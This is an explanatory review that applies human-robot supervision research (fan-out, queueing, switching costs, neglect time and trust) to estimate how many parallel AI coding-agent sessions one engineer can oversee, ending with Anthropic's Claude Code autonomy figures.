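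Unnoticed requests leave both the sessions and the engineer idle more of the time. If requests from the five sessions also go unnoticed for an average of ten minutes, the average number of sessions running falls from 3.2 to 2.6, and the engineer is busy 64% of the time instead of 80%. An engineer who looks only at the 64% might conclude that there is room for another session, when the real problem is missed requests.

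### Performance above 70% utilization

Utilization is the share of working time an operator spends on tasks. According to Cummings and Mitchell, several studies have found that performance gets significantly worse when utilization exceeds 70%. By that standard, the engineer in the example should stop at four sessions, because a fifth raises utilization from 69% to 80%.

They cite three works for this finding: an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain, a book by Rouse on models of human-machine interaction, and Schmidt's 1978 queueing analysis of air traffic controllers' workload.

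In the experiment, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles and redirected them in flight to urgent targets. With 16 missiles, people did significantly worse on three measures of performance and had poorer situation awareness. The researchers concluded that 70% utilization was a valid threshold for predicting the decline. They noted a similar pattern among air traffic controllers, who had done worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11. But the threshold is only approximate, because the experiment tested just three missile counts.

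Schmidt modelled the air traffic controller as a queue with a single server, much like the engineer in the calculation above. Queueing theory predicts longer waits as utilization rises, but no sudden change at 70%. In the simplest queue, where the supply of requests is unlimited, the average time in the queue is

IT × u/(1 − u)

where u is utilization. With five-minute interactions, the wait is 5 minutes at 50% utilization, about 12 minutes at 70%, 20 minutes at 80% and 45 minutes at 90%. The wait gets steadily worse, and where it becomes unacceptable depends on how long the machines can afford to wait.

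Busy operators may also be slower to notice problems, which would add to the queueing delay. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, tested this with 74 people who supervised simulated vehicles. When the operator's utilization was high, lapses in attention made vehicles wait longer. A computer simulation of the operator matched the experimental results more closely when it included this relationship, and its predictions for other teams of vehicles also improved.

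Nehme measured how quickly people responded at different levels of utilization when a threat area appeared in a vehicle's path. When all the vehicles were alike, responses took significantly longer at 70–80% and 80–90% utilization than at 60–70%, which fits a threshold near 70% quite well.

The pattern was less consistent with mixed vehicles. In moderately mixed teams, people were slow at 80–90% but also at 30–40%, perhaps because they had too little to do at the lower level. In the most varied teams, delays were already longer at 60–70% than at 30–40%.

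Much of this evidence comes from one research group. Cummings was an author of the missile experiment and the 2010 study, and supervised Nehme's thesis. The tasks were also more urgent than most coding work, with threats to avoid and targets that had to be hit on time. The 70% figure is a reasonable warning for an engineer whose days are packed with requests, but not a basis for choosing between four sessions and five. Measuring utilization would also mean counting the engineer's other work, such as meetings and questions from colleagues.

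### Telling operators which robot to serve next

Software could reduce both kinds of waiting if it detected when a machine needed help and showed the operator which one to deal with. Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested this idea in two experiments, reported in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*. People searched a simulated office building for disaster victims, using robots that explored by themselves. When a robot got into trouble, the operator had to steer it by hand to its next waypoint, where it could continue alone.

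The researchers tested whether software could direct people's attention to a particular robot without making them less effective. In the first experiment, 30 people each supervised six robots in three 15-minute sessions. One session had no alarms. In another, an "open queue" panel showed the status of every robot, and the operator chose which to help. In the remaining session, called "first come, first served", the panel showed one alarm at a time, and the operator had to resolve it before seeing the next.

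All the failures were equally difficult, so the order should not have mattered. If people could follow directions without losing efficiency, the two alarm systems should have worked equally well, but the open queue had the advantage:

| | Open queue | First come, first served | No alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time to detect failures | 933 seconds | 1,120 seconds | 1,210 seconds |
| Total delay before selecting a robot that had a victim in view | 1,303 seconds | 1,548 seconds | 1,559 seconds |

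The only statistically significant difference in detecting failures was between the open queue and no alarms. People responded to victims significantly faster with the open queue than with either alternative, but they found about the same number of victims in all three conditions, so the faster responses did not improve the main result of the search.

The second experiment gave software a better chance to help. The robots had four types of failure, which took different lengths of time to fix, and the software could show the alarm for the quickest repair first. This rule, "shortest job first", is a proven way to minimize the average wait in a queue. If an engineer has a one-minute question and a 20-minute review waiting, answering the question first delays the review by one minute, while doing the review first delays the question by 20.

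Thirty people supervised eight robots under each of three arrangements. They fixed an average of 17.8 failures with the open queue, 17 with shortest job first and 15.7 with first come, first served. The gap between the open queue and shortest job first was small, but the researchers had expected shortest job first to do best. With the open queue, participants were also fastest at marking a victim on the map after selecting the robot that had found the victim, which suggests that they understood the situation better.

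People missed fewer victims when their attention was directed, an average of 13 with shortest job first and 11 with first come, first served, compared with 15 with the open queue. Lewis and colleagues suggest that people who didn't have to monitor the robots and choose between them had more attention left for the search. People with the open queue also reported more frustration. People again found about the same number of victims under every arrangement.

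Lewis and colleagues offer two explanations for the disappointing results. People who cannot choose the next robot may lose time reorienting themselves, particularly if that robot is in a distant part of the building. Alternatively, the software's order may have conflicted with their plans, so they followed it less readily.

The design also makes it hard to separate the effect of the order from the effect of hiding information. With directed attention, people saw only one alarm, so they could not tell what else was wrong or plan ahead. A list that shows every problem and recommends one might do better than either arrangement, but the experiments did not include such a list.

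Other research is also mixed on how well people choose the order of tasks themselves. Nehme describes an experiment by Neth and colleagues in which people tended several progress bars and did worse than most of the computer programs in the comparison, partly because they chose a poor order. That task was very simple and only involved clicking buttons. In a more realistic task, Crandall and Cummings found that operators could do better than an order that was optimal according to a model. The operators also said they preferred flexible support that left room for their own judgement.

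Scheduling seems more promising in computer simulations. *Scheduling for Humans in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reports that robots surveyed an area much faster when the operator's tasks were ordered to return robots to autonomous work sooner, rather than first come, first served. The schedule also changed the largest team one person could manage. Results from Lewis and colleagues suggest that some of this gain may disappear when real people have to follow the schedule.

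Alerts can also be more selective without dictating the order in which the operator handles problems. *Dynamic Operator Overload* used eye tracking to predict when an operator was about to let a drone fly into a hazard. Alerting operators at those moments halved the damage to the drones compared with giving no alerts.

This evidence favours a screen that shows every session needing attention and lets the engineer choose which to handle first. Anthropic's agent view already works roughly like this. It would also help to show an estimate of how long each request will take, so the engineer can answer one-minute questions before starting a long review.

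### Machines that decide whether to ask

Shortening the queue is another way to reduce waiting. Raeissi and Farinelli (2018), in *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction*, simulated water-quality monitoring boats that could either join the operator's queue for help with a problem or carry on alone. In queueing theory, deciding not to join is called balking.

Whether a boat should queue for help depends on how risky it is to carry on without it and how long the queue is. Without help, a boat with a low battery had a 90% chance of failing, compared with 40% for one about to cross a dangerous area and 20% for one about to lose its connection. A failure took the operator longer to fix than the original problem would have. The boats learned by trial and error when to ask, which reduced the team's total idle time by up to 68% compared with always joining a first-come,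 first-served queue.

A coding agent faces much the same choice when a request is unclear. It can stop and ask, or it can make an assumption, record it and continue. If the engineer is free, asking causes little delay. If four other sessions are waiting, it may be better to guess the name of a button and let the engineer correct it later. But a wrong guess about how to delete old user accounts could cause far more work than waiting would have. The boat results came from a simulation in which the risks of failure were known, and a coding agent's estimate of its own risk of failure may be much less reliable.

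### When a machine can wait and when it cannot

Some models of fan-out let a machine that needs help wait until the operator is free, while others require the operator to be available whenever a machine needs help. The 2005 test by Crandall and colleagues is the stricter kind, in which a set of robots fails if any of them would have to wait.

Whether a model assumes that sessions can wait can completely change its estimate of how many one engineer can supervise. In the queueing example, eight sessions are inefficient but workable if they can wait. Even two are too many if they can't, because one request in five comes while the engineer is busy with the other session. With five sessions, more than two in three requests come while the engineer is busy.

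Drones can often wait for the operator, but only for a limited time. A drone circling over a target can wait for a while, but it may miss the time set for the attack. One heading towards a threat area can't wait long. Cummings and Mitchell included wait time in their equation partly because they thought a long enough wait could make the whole system fail.

Most paused coding sessions can wait. If a session stops to ask about old user accounts, its files will be the same an hour later, whereas a waiting drone can run out of fuel or drift off course. The delay means the feature is finished later, and the engineer may need longer to remember what it was about. Developers do miss requests for input, but this usually wastes time without putting anything at risk. The large drop in capacity that Cummings and Mitchell found is therefore a poor guide to how many coding sessions are safe, although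 it does show how much output an engineer can lose by not noticing paused sessions.

There are exceptions, and they depend on what is happening outside the session:

- If a session is repairing a service that is down, users are affected for as long as it waits. The same is true of a fix for a security flaw that attackers are already using.
- A session may pause halfway through a change to a live system, such as moving customer records to a new database. The system can then be left in a state that was only meant to last a few seconds.
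- A paused session may be holding something others need, such as the only test machine or a lock that prevents changes to a database. One unanswered question can then stop several people's work.
- Some waits have a time limit. A temporary login may expire, or a remote machine may shut down and lose work that the agent has not saved.

Ordinary sessions can also take more time to complete the longer they are left. While a finished change waits for review, colleagues keep merging their own work, and after a few days the change may conflict with the new version of the project.

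An engineer can run these urgent sessions alongside ordinary ones if the ordinary work is easy to interrupt. An urgent session should go to the front of the queue, so planning should depend on how quickly the engineer will notice it and whether they can drop what they are doing, rather than on the average wait in the table. A session that is still running but doing the wrong thing is a separate danger, since it may do harm without ever alerting the engineer.

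## The cost of switching between vehicles or sessions

The switching cost is the extra time and errors that come from moving between sessions. Suppose an engineer is halfway through reviewing a new login system when another session stops to ask what to do with old user accounts. Typing the answer takes two minutes. The engineer then has to find their place in the review, remember which parts of the change looked doubtful, and perhaps reread the last 50 lines.

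A switch has four steps. The engineer leaves one task, notices that another needs attention, recalls that task's goal and progress, and acts. When an alert causes the switch, noticing comes first. Each step can go wrong. An engineer who leaves in a hurry may forget a half-formed thought about a bug, and noticing late leaves the other session idle. An engineer who misremembers a session's state may give it an outdated instruction.

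Psychologists often measure the recall step by the resumption lag, the time from the end of an interruption to the person's first action on the original task. Another branch of psychology uses the term "task switching" for switches between tasks that take a few hundred milliseconds. Switching adds a fraction of that time, so those figures have little bearing on drones or coding sessions.

### Why it takes time to resume a task

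In 2002, the psychologists Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton proposed an explanation called memory for goals. In their model, every goal in a person's memory has a level of activation, and the person acts on the most active one. When someone puts a task aside, the activation of its goal decays, while the fresh goals of the new task compete with it. To resume the task, the person has to make the old goal the most active one again.

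Rehearsal and cues both help a person return to an interrupted goal. Rehearsal means thinking about the goal from time to time during the interruption. A cue is something in the surroundings that the person linked to the goal before leaving. For example, an engineer might look at line 240 and think "check what happens if the account is already gone" before turning away. Seeing line 240 again then helps bring back the thought.

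In *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis tested the model in three experiments in which people alternated between an interactive task and interruptions of different lengths and difficulty. People took longer to resume the task after longer interruptions, as they should if goals decay, and after more demanding ones. The effect of an interruption's length also depended on how demanding it was. Monk and colleagues took this as support for the idea that rehearsing a goal helps people resume it, since demanding interruptions leave little opportunity to rehearse.

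The measurements of decay cover interruptions of up to one minute, while an engineer may leave a coding session for 20 minutes or overnight. The time needed to resume probably doesn't keep rising at the same rate over these longer absences. Once the engineer has completely forgotten the goal, they have to work it out again from the prompt and the code, and the time this takes depends more on the task than on the length of the absence.

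The model also suggests that some moments are much better than others to leave a session. An engineer who has just sent a prompt has put the goal into words and has no step half finished. An alert is likely to be more disruptive in the middle of a review, when the engineer has several doubts in mind and has written none of them down.

### Switching costs in robot experiments

In maze experiments, Crandall and colleagues found a switching cost for all three ways of controlling a robot. They used the recovery curves to estimate the switching interval, their term for the delay before a neglected robot's performance starts to recover. They warned that this estimate might not always be accurate and left a closer study of switching costs to later work.

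*Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007) reports another experiment, which examined the noticing step. Sixteen people guided a simulated robot through a maze while solving as many two-digit sums as they could. They either drove the robot directly or gave it a series of waypoints to follow. The robot stopped when it got stuck or reached the end of its path. In some conditions, a sound and a flashing icon signaled that it was stuck, while other conditions had no signal.

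Without the signal, people were significantly slower to deal with a stopped robot when it had been following waypoints, which left them freer to get absorbed in the sums. The signal removed this difference. The delays were only a few seconds even in the worst condition, but these people had one robot and knew it would soon need attention. The result is a reason for engineers to turn on notifications, particularly for long unattended runs, although a notification doesn't help with the recall that follows.

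Switching costs also vary with what the operator has been doing. Whetten and colleagues mention that Goodrich and co-workers extended the fan-out model to cover switching costs and mixed robots. That research considered operators who had to analyse video from every robot, and found that switching costs could be high and differed between tasks.

In a simulated game of capture the flag, people supervised teams of four or eight partly autonomous robots. They acted faster when they repeated the same kind of action than when they chose to switch to a different kind. Switching took longer when the robots were more automated. The number of robots did not affect the extra time that switching took.

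That last result is encouraging for anyone who wants to add another machine of the same kind. But an engineer with more sessions is usually away from each one for longer, and the results from Monk and colleagues suggest that longer absences make resuming slower. Both findings could be true if the game's operators could see most of what they needed on the screen and had little to remember.

Whether people choose the switch themselves may also matter, as the alarm experiments described earlier suggested. *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, by Lewis, Chien and colleagues, reanalyzes the data and identifies distance as another possible factor. A session that works on the same part of the program might be the coding equivalent of a nearby robot.

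### Adding the switching cost to the equation

A switching cost, C, adds to the time the operator must spend on each interaction:

FO = NT/(IT + C) + 1

This equation has the same form as the one with wait time, but during C the engineer is busy catching up and can't help any session. While a session waits in the queue, the engineer can still help another one.

With a neglect time of 20 minutes and an interaction time of 5 minutes, a switching time of 1 minute reduces fan-out from 5 to 20/6 + 1, or about 4.3. A switching time of 5 minutes reduces it to 20/10 + 1, or 3, and the engineer then spends half of all supervising time catching up after switches.

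Switching costs reduce output by more than they reduce fan-out. With no switching cost, the engineer can complete 12 interactions an hour, each of which starts another 20-minute run. With a C of 5 minutes, the engineer can complete only 6, so the number of runs falls by half, while the number of sessions falls by 40%.

The next table also shows what happens to an engineer who keeps four sessions open anyway. The last two columns use the same random timing as the earlier queueing example but add C to each interaction.

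| Switching cost | Fan-out | Interactions per hour at full fan-out | Engineer busy, four sessions | Average number running, four sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 5 | 12 | 69% | 2.8 |
| 1 minute | 4.3 | 10 | 76% | 2.5 |
| 5 minutes | 3 | 6 | 90% | 1.8 |

If each switch takes 5 minutes, the engineer is busy nine-tenths of the time and fewer than two of the four sessions are running. The engineer would feel fully occupied and could easily mistake that for high productivity.

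An engineer can also easily count the switching cost, C, twice. Olsen and Wood treated context switching as part of interaction time, so an interaction time measured while the engineer runs several sessions already includes C. C belongs in the equation as a separate term only if the 5 minutes of interaction time were measured in sessions the engineer never left.

Crandall and colleagues included the switching interval in neglect time, because the robot's performance was still falling during that interval. If neglect time is measured that way, the calculation becomes (NT + IT)/(IT + C), which gives 2.5 for a C of 5 minutes. The formula with "+ 1" suits the coding example better, because the session has already stopped when the engineer starts to catch up.

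C is an average that the engineer can partly control. Two questions from the same session require one switch if the engineer answers them together and two if another session comes in between. Having a session collect its small questions and ask them all at once can therefore save time, if the session has other work to do until then.

### What is known about programmers

The best-known figure for the cost of an interruption is about 23 minutes, usually credited to Gloria Mark, a researcher who observed office workers. It measures how long people took to return to the interrupted work, including time spent on other tasks in between, though writers often describe it as the time a person needs to regain concentration. It is therefore closer to the time a session spends neglected than to the switching cost. An engineer who used it as C would get a fan-out of 20/28 + 1, or 1.7, and might wrongly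 conclude that even two sessions were too many.

Minelli and colleagues analyzed editor logs and found that developers spent about 70% of their time understanding code, which included reading and navigating it. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as a baseline from before AI assistants were common. If understanding takes most of the time even in ordinary programming, rebuilding it after a switch is likely to take longer than typing the next instruction.

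Sergeyuk and colleagues examined whether AI changes how often developers switch. They worked with JetBrains, which makes code editors, and analysed about 152 million events logged over two years from 800 developers. Half of the developers used AI. They also surveyed 62 professionals who had used AI for coding and interviewed five of them.

In the logs, AI users wrote much more code, deleted much more and switched contexts more often. The survey respondents thought they had become more productive but noticed little change in anything else, including context switching. The researchers concluded that AI shifts developers' effort toward more fragmented and reactive work, and that developers don't always notice the shift.

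The gap between the logs and the survey is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because the logs record switching between windows, while the survey asked about switching between "different tasks or thought processes". A developer who opens a browser to read an error message changes windows without changing tasks. The survey respondents were also a small, self-selected group. The researchers sent 1,231 invitations and received 67 complete responses, five of them from people who had not used AI for coding.

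The study also didn't assign developers to use AI, so those who chose to use it may already have worked differently from those who didn't. Most respondents used chatbots and assistants that suggest code, such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, rather than several agents at once. The study shows that switching can increase without people noticing, but it can't provide a value for C.

An engineer can estimate that value by timing how long it takes to give a useful reply after opening a session, and comparing similar requests from sessions left a minute ago and an hour ago. The difference is a rough measure of the switching cost, though it leaves out mistakes and the time needed to return to the other task.

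### Waits too short to leave

The fan-out equation assumes that an engineer can spend all of a session's neglect time on something else. This is reasonable when the neglect time is 20 minutes but not when it is 3 minutes. If the engineer needs a minute to get into the other task and another minute to get back into the session, only one of the 3 minutes is left for useful work.

Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, call these intervals "micro-waits". The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, interviewed 12 people at a large technology company: four software engineers, four designers and four researchers. All regularly used agents that kept them waiting for between 15 seconds and several minutes. The interviewers asked each person to go through two or three recent waits instead of describing a typical day.

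The main difficulty was that nobody could predict how long a wait would last. One person said an agent might finish in five seconds or in an hour. Ten of the 12 people often stayed and watched for errors, and one had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But watching often felt like a waste of time, and most people found the agent's running account of its work hard to follow. One regularly missed the end of a run despite watching for it.

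Eleven people left the session to do other work, and seven looked at their phones or social media. They often spent longer on these activities than they had intended. People who opened a second chat to plan the next step found that it had none of the first chat's context, and some started another agent run just to collect that context again.

Pu and colleagues point out that an agent, unlike an ordinary task such as a half-written report, may finish, get stuck or ask a question at any moment after the person turns away. Part of the person's attention therefore stays on the agent. Under the memory model, this might keep the old goal active, but it also leaves less attention for the new task.

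The researchers then built Sidecar, a second chat that sits beside the main one and has access to everything in it. Sidecar lists decisions the agent has made without asking and suggests directions to explore. The user can try out ideas there without affecting the agent's work, then move the good ones to the main chat.

Sixteen people made a web application and a video, with and without Sidecar. They spent less time away from the task when they used it, felt less distracted and noticed decisions that their prompts had left open. Their mental workload also went up. They welcomed the extra thinking about the problem, but they had to work out what Sidecar's suggestions meant and how they related to the main conversation.

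Sidecar reduces switching by giving people a reason to stay with one agent, so it does little to raise the number of agents they can run. For short waits, staying may still be better than starting another session, which gives the engineer more to supervise. Three minutes spent finding a gap in the instructions could prevent a 20-minute run in the wrong direction.

### Why a coding session is harder to pick up than a drone

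A drone operator can see most of what matters on a map: where each drone is, where it is heading and what threatens it. Experiments on interruptions suggest that memory for location plays a key part in resuming a task, and a map lets operators use that memory. But a map of the current situation doesn't show what has changed since the operator last looked. In laboratory tests, people shown two versions of a picture with a short blank in between need considerable time and effort to find even a prominent difference.

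The screen shows the files and latest messages for a coding task, but the engineer also needs to know, for example, why the login system stores sessions in a database, which alternative the team rejected and what still seemed risky an hour ago. Some of this exists only in the engineer's memory, and an engineer who forgets it may approve a change that undoes an earlier decision.

Parallel coding tasks also tend to differ from one another more than drones do. An operator can apply knowledge of one drone to the others, but an engineer may go from a database migration to a page layout and then to a failing test in another programming language. If robot operators slow down when they change from one kind of action to another, engineers probably slow down on most switches.

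The robot experiments are good evidence that switching takes time, and that how much time depends on the task. The switching times in them, mostly in seconds, are probably too low for substantial coding work but may be about right for small, self-contained jobs such as approving a command or clearing a warning. This is another reason to choose such jobs for the second and third sessions.

### Summaries and saved histories

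A coding session is easier to resume because it leaves a written record. The original prompt contains the goal, the messages show what the agent tried, and the diff shows what it changed. An engineer can read some of what they would otherwise have to remember, which someone returning to their own half-written program often can't do.

*Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, includes a written list of past events among the tools that help drone operators recover from an interruption. Such a list helps operators spot what has changed.

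The people who struggled to follow their agents' work found that a full history is often too long to help. A short summary is more useful, particularly if it gives the goal, the decisions made since the engineer last checked and the question that needs an answer now. If such a summary cut the switching time from 5 minutes to 2, including the time to read it, fan-out in the example would rise from 3 to about 3.9.

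That saving is hypothetical. The Sidecar test measured how people spent short waits and how focused they felt, and in an experiment, a dashboard for parallel sessions reduced the switching that engineers reported. Neither result shows how many minutes a summary saves when an engineer returns to a session after an hour.

Before switching to another session, an engineer can type a one-line reminder of what they meant to do next, such as "next: check that a deleted account can be restored". This takes a few seconds and is most useful in the middle of a review, when the engineer has the most to forget. The agent's summary can't replace this note, because it can't include doubts that the engineer never wrote down.

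## How long the operator can safely look away

An engineer who leaves one coding session to work on another has to guess how long the first can run without help, and robot operators make the same guess about their robots. Neglect time is how long a person can leave a machine alone before its performance falls too far. It should describe the machine, but in practice it also reflects the operator's guess. If an operator goes back to a robot every 30 seconds, the robot may need help that often, or the operator may be nervous.

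The 2020 review *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* lists several interpretations of neglect tolerance: a drop in performance below expectations, the time needed to catch up, the idle period, and the time a machine operates without intervention.

### Separating the robot's ability from the operator's estimate

In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson, Sevil and Goodrich replace neglect time with two quantities: how long a robot can operate by itself, and how long a person estimates it can. The first quantity sets the potential fan-out, an upper limit under ideal conditions. The actual fan-out depends on both quantities and falls further below the potential as the gap between them grows. In a study comparing the models, the two most common older ones overestimated fan-out, and the new one was more accurate.

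Perkins, Sevil and Johnson (2025), in *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams*, repeated the comparison in a new test setting, where the environment, the robots' behaviour and the interactions with people all added uncertainty. The new model was again more accurate, and it kept its upper limit after the researchers corrected for measurement error, while the older models had no limit. The limit matters because NT/IT + 1 can be calculated for any neglect time, however long. If an engineer returns to each session after an hour and spends five minutes on it, the formula gives a fan-out of 13, even if every session stopped after 20 minutes.

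The dissertation by Perkins, which covers three successive experiments, describes the human side a little differently, as the operator's "attentional strategy". An engineer may believe that a session can run for 20 minutes and still check it after five, because a mistake would be serious. The number of sessions the engineer can supervise then depends on when they actually check. Perkins concludes that the number of robots one operator can supervise depends on how well the operator's attention matches the robots' ability, and not on autonomy alone. By that account, a more capable agent doesn't let an engineer supervise more sessions until the engineer leaves it alone for longer.

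The dissertation also extends the model to commands sent to a group of robots at once, which the older formulas can't represent. Large teams needed such commands, but as teams grew, operators were measurably less able to observe and direct individual robots. An operator who sees less of each robot may also find it harder to judge how long that robot can run alone.

Perkins helped build the model and took part in all of these tests, so results from an unconnected group would strengthen the case. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* seems to point the other way, finding that the largest team a person can manage is always at least as large as the fan-out equation predicts. That result comes from mathematics and simulation and reflects variation in neglect and interaction times. The queueing example showed the same effect, since eight sessions got more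 done than five even though the calculated fan-out was five. But a simulated operator returns early out of doubt, or late out of misplaced confidence, only if someone programs it to.

### Checking after 5 minutes or after 60

The table below compares four ways of supervising the session that can run for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention. It uses the attention arithmetic of the 2003 formula, not the equations of the 2025 model. It assumes that a quick check takes one minute and doesn't interrupt the agent. It also assumes that a session that has been off course for 40 minutes takes 15 minutes to sort out instead of 5, and that the engineer throws away those 40 minutes of work.

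| When the engineer looks | Attention per run | Sessions the engineer can look after | Sessions doing useful work at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 20 minutes, when the session stops | 5 minutes | 5 | 4 |
| Every 5 minutes, and when it stops | 8 minutes | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| At 60 minutes, after it stalled at 20 | 5 minutes | 13 | 4 |
| At 60 minutes, after it went off course at 20 | 15 minutes | 5 | 1.3 |

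An engineer who checks every five minutes loses more than a third of the potential fan-out, even though each check is short. The loss is greater if the engineer also needs a minute to catch up after each switch. That engineer can supervise only 2.2 sessions, compared with 4.3 for one who waits until a session stops.

When an engineer comes back after an hour to a stalled session, the session has sat idle but the engineer has lost no working time. With only five sessions, an average of 1.5 would be running. Opening more sessions recovers the lost output, and with 13 it is as high as under perfect timing, though each task takes much longer to finish.

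Extra sessions don't help if the agent has spent 40 minutes building the wrong thing. The engineer is busy all day with five sessions, and little more than one of them is doing useful work. So the harm from returning late depends heavily on whether the agent stops or carries on when it is unsure.

An engineer can use the same figures to estimate when an early check is worthwhile. If catching a wrong turn early saves ten minutes of rework, a one-minute check saves time overall when it catches a wrong turn in more than one run in ten. A single look at the agent's plan could easily save time on an unfamiliar task, but three checks on a routine repair probably wouldn't.

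### Too little trust and too much

The operators in the first fan-out experiments often redirected robots that could have carried on alone. *Human-Robot Interaction using VAHR* (2023) describes a way to measure the time this distrust takes up. It counts both the time spent on commands and "indirect" interaction time, which a distrustful person spends monitoring a robot after sending it off to work independently. Researchers can estimate trust with a questionnaire. For an engineer, indirect interaction time is the time spent watching messages without typing anything, which a log of prompts would not record.

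*Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control* (2019) describes a trade-off for people working with several robots. Detailed control gives operators more interaction and a greater sense of trust in the system, but also more work and stress. High-level control lightens the workload, but often leaves operators bored and with poorer situation awareness. They are then "out of the loop" and perform worse when the robots need help.

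*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this older research to AI agents. It draws on the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which the more a system does by itself, the less practice and awareness its operator has when something goes wrong. The paper also discusses complacency, in which people stop watching a system closely because it usually works, and automation bias, in which people accept its suggestions even when they are wrong. Complacency can lead an engineer who has checked 19 good results in a row to skip checking the twentieth.

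This is a position paper that collects evidence for one side, and some of that evidence comes from self-reports or from quite different uses of AI, such as writing essays. It is better evidence that over-trust happens than of how often it happens.

Imperfect alarms use up the operator's attention, even if the operator ignores every machine until an alarm goes off. Elara, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), who worked with humanoid soccer robots, point out in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that the usual fan-out measure ignores false alarms.

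False alarms are a particular problem when failures are rare. Suppose 5 of 100 finished coding sessions contain a serious mistake, and a warning system flags 4 of them, along with 19 of the 95 good sessions. Then 19 of the 23 warnings are false, and checking those at five minutes each takes 95 minutes. If the engineer starts skimming warnings, the four real ones also get less attention. The mistake that wasn't flagged may get the least, because the engineer takes the lack of a warning as a good sign.

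### Swarms that do better when left alone

The fan-out models assume that a machine does worse the longer its operator neglects it. This does not always hold for swarms, large groups of simple robots that coordinate with their neighbours. An operator can sometimes get a better result from a swarm by waiting before giving the next command, an effect called "neglect benevolence".

In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) had 21 people each guide a simulated swarm of 40 robots in a search for targets. When the operator chose a direction, each robot received it with a random error. Every two seconds, each robot adjusted its heading to the average of its own and its neighbours' headings, so the errors gradually evened out. A new command introduced new errors, which the robots had to even out again.

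Everyone did the search three times: once with no delay, once with a 10-second delay in each direction, and once with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be. Connectivity measures how well the swarm held together. A target counted as found only when six robots detected it at the same time.

| | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average commands | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
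| Connectivity | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Targets found, out of 40 | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |

With a delay, people waited to see what a command had done before giving another, and the swarm held together better. But they found significantly fewer targets than with no delay, unless they had the predictive display, in which case they did about as well. The experiment therefore shows that frequent commands can break up a swarm, but not that waiting between commands improves the search. Operators did equally well whether they let the robots agree on a heading first or pulled the swarm together early and accepted less accurate headings.

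The theoretical case is firmer. In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) proved that neglect benevolence exists for a class of mathematical systems and gave an algorithm for finding the best moment to intervene. They think people have a limited ability to estimate that moment and suggest that software could help. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* describes a task in which people had to redirect a swarm from one goal to another. Acting immediately did not always get the swarm there fastest, but people could learn to time their commands fairly well.

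A coding agent working alone has no neighbours to agree with, so the swarm result doesn't carry over directly, but there is a weaker parallel. Halfway through a large refactor, tests often fail because the agent has changed one part of the code and not yet the others. An engineer who sees the failures and orders a repair may get a patch for a problem that was about to disappear. This affects when the engineer should look more than whether to look. The engineer can make sense of the agent's plan before editing starts and of the code once editing is done.

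### How long people leave Claude Code alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the largest set of figures on how people supervise a coding agent. For Claude Code, the company measured "turns", which begin when the agent starts working and end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic concludes that better models were not the only cause. It suggests that experienced users were also learning to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious work.

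A turn is closer to activity time than to neglect time, because it is measured the same way whether the user watched throughout or walked away. Still, the median suggests that most turns in that period left no time for a second session.

The way people supervised the agent changed with experience:

- Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.
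- Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns. More experienced users did so in around 9%.

Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something needs correcting. This is plausible, and users who approve every action may not be supervising more closely. Willison thinks "confirmation fatigue" is real and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps clearly won't make agents safe.

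The figures don't show whether experienced users leave a session alone for about as long as it can do good work, because they don't identify which turns needed an interruption. If users interrupt 9 turns in 100, those may be the only 9 that had gone wrong, or 30 may have gone wrong and users missed at least 21 of them.

Users also interrupt for reasons other than mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself categorized, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

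The comparison by experience has other weaknesses. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from other users from the start, and people who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

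How much the figure shows about trust also depends on the default settings. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, users couldn't start a large task and walk away under the manual default, so they had to choose automatic approval deliberately. Sessions now usually start in auto mode, so a similar figure would show less about trust.

Anthropic suspects that people generally trust the agent too little. It notes that METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, while only one turn in a thousand ran for more than about 42 minutes. But as Anthropic acknowledges, five hours is the time a person would need, not the time the agent runs. The model also succeeds at tasks of that length only half the time, and few engineers would leave a session unattended with that success rate.

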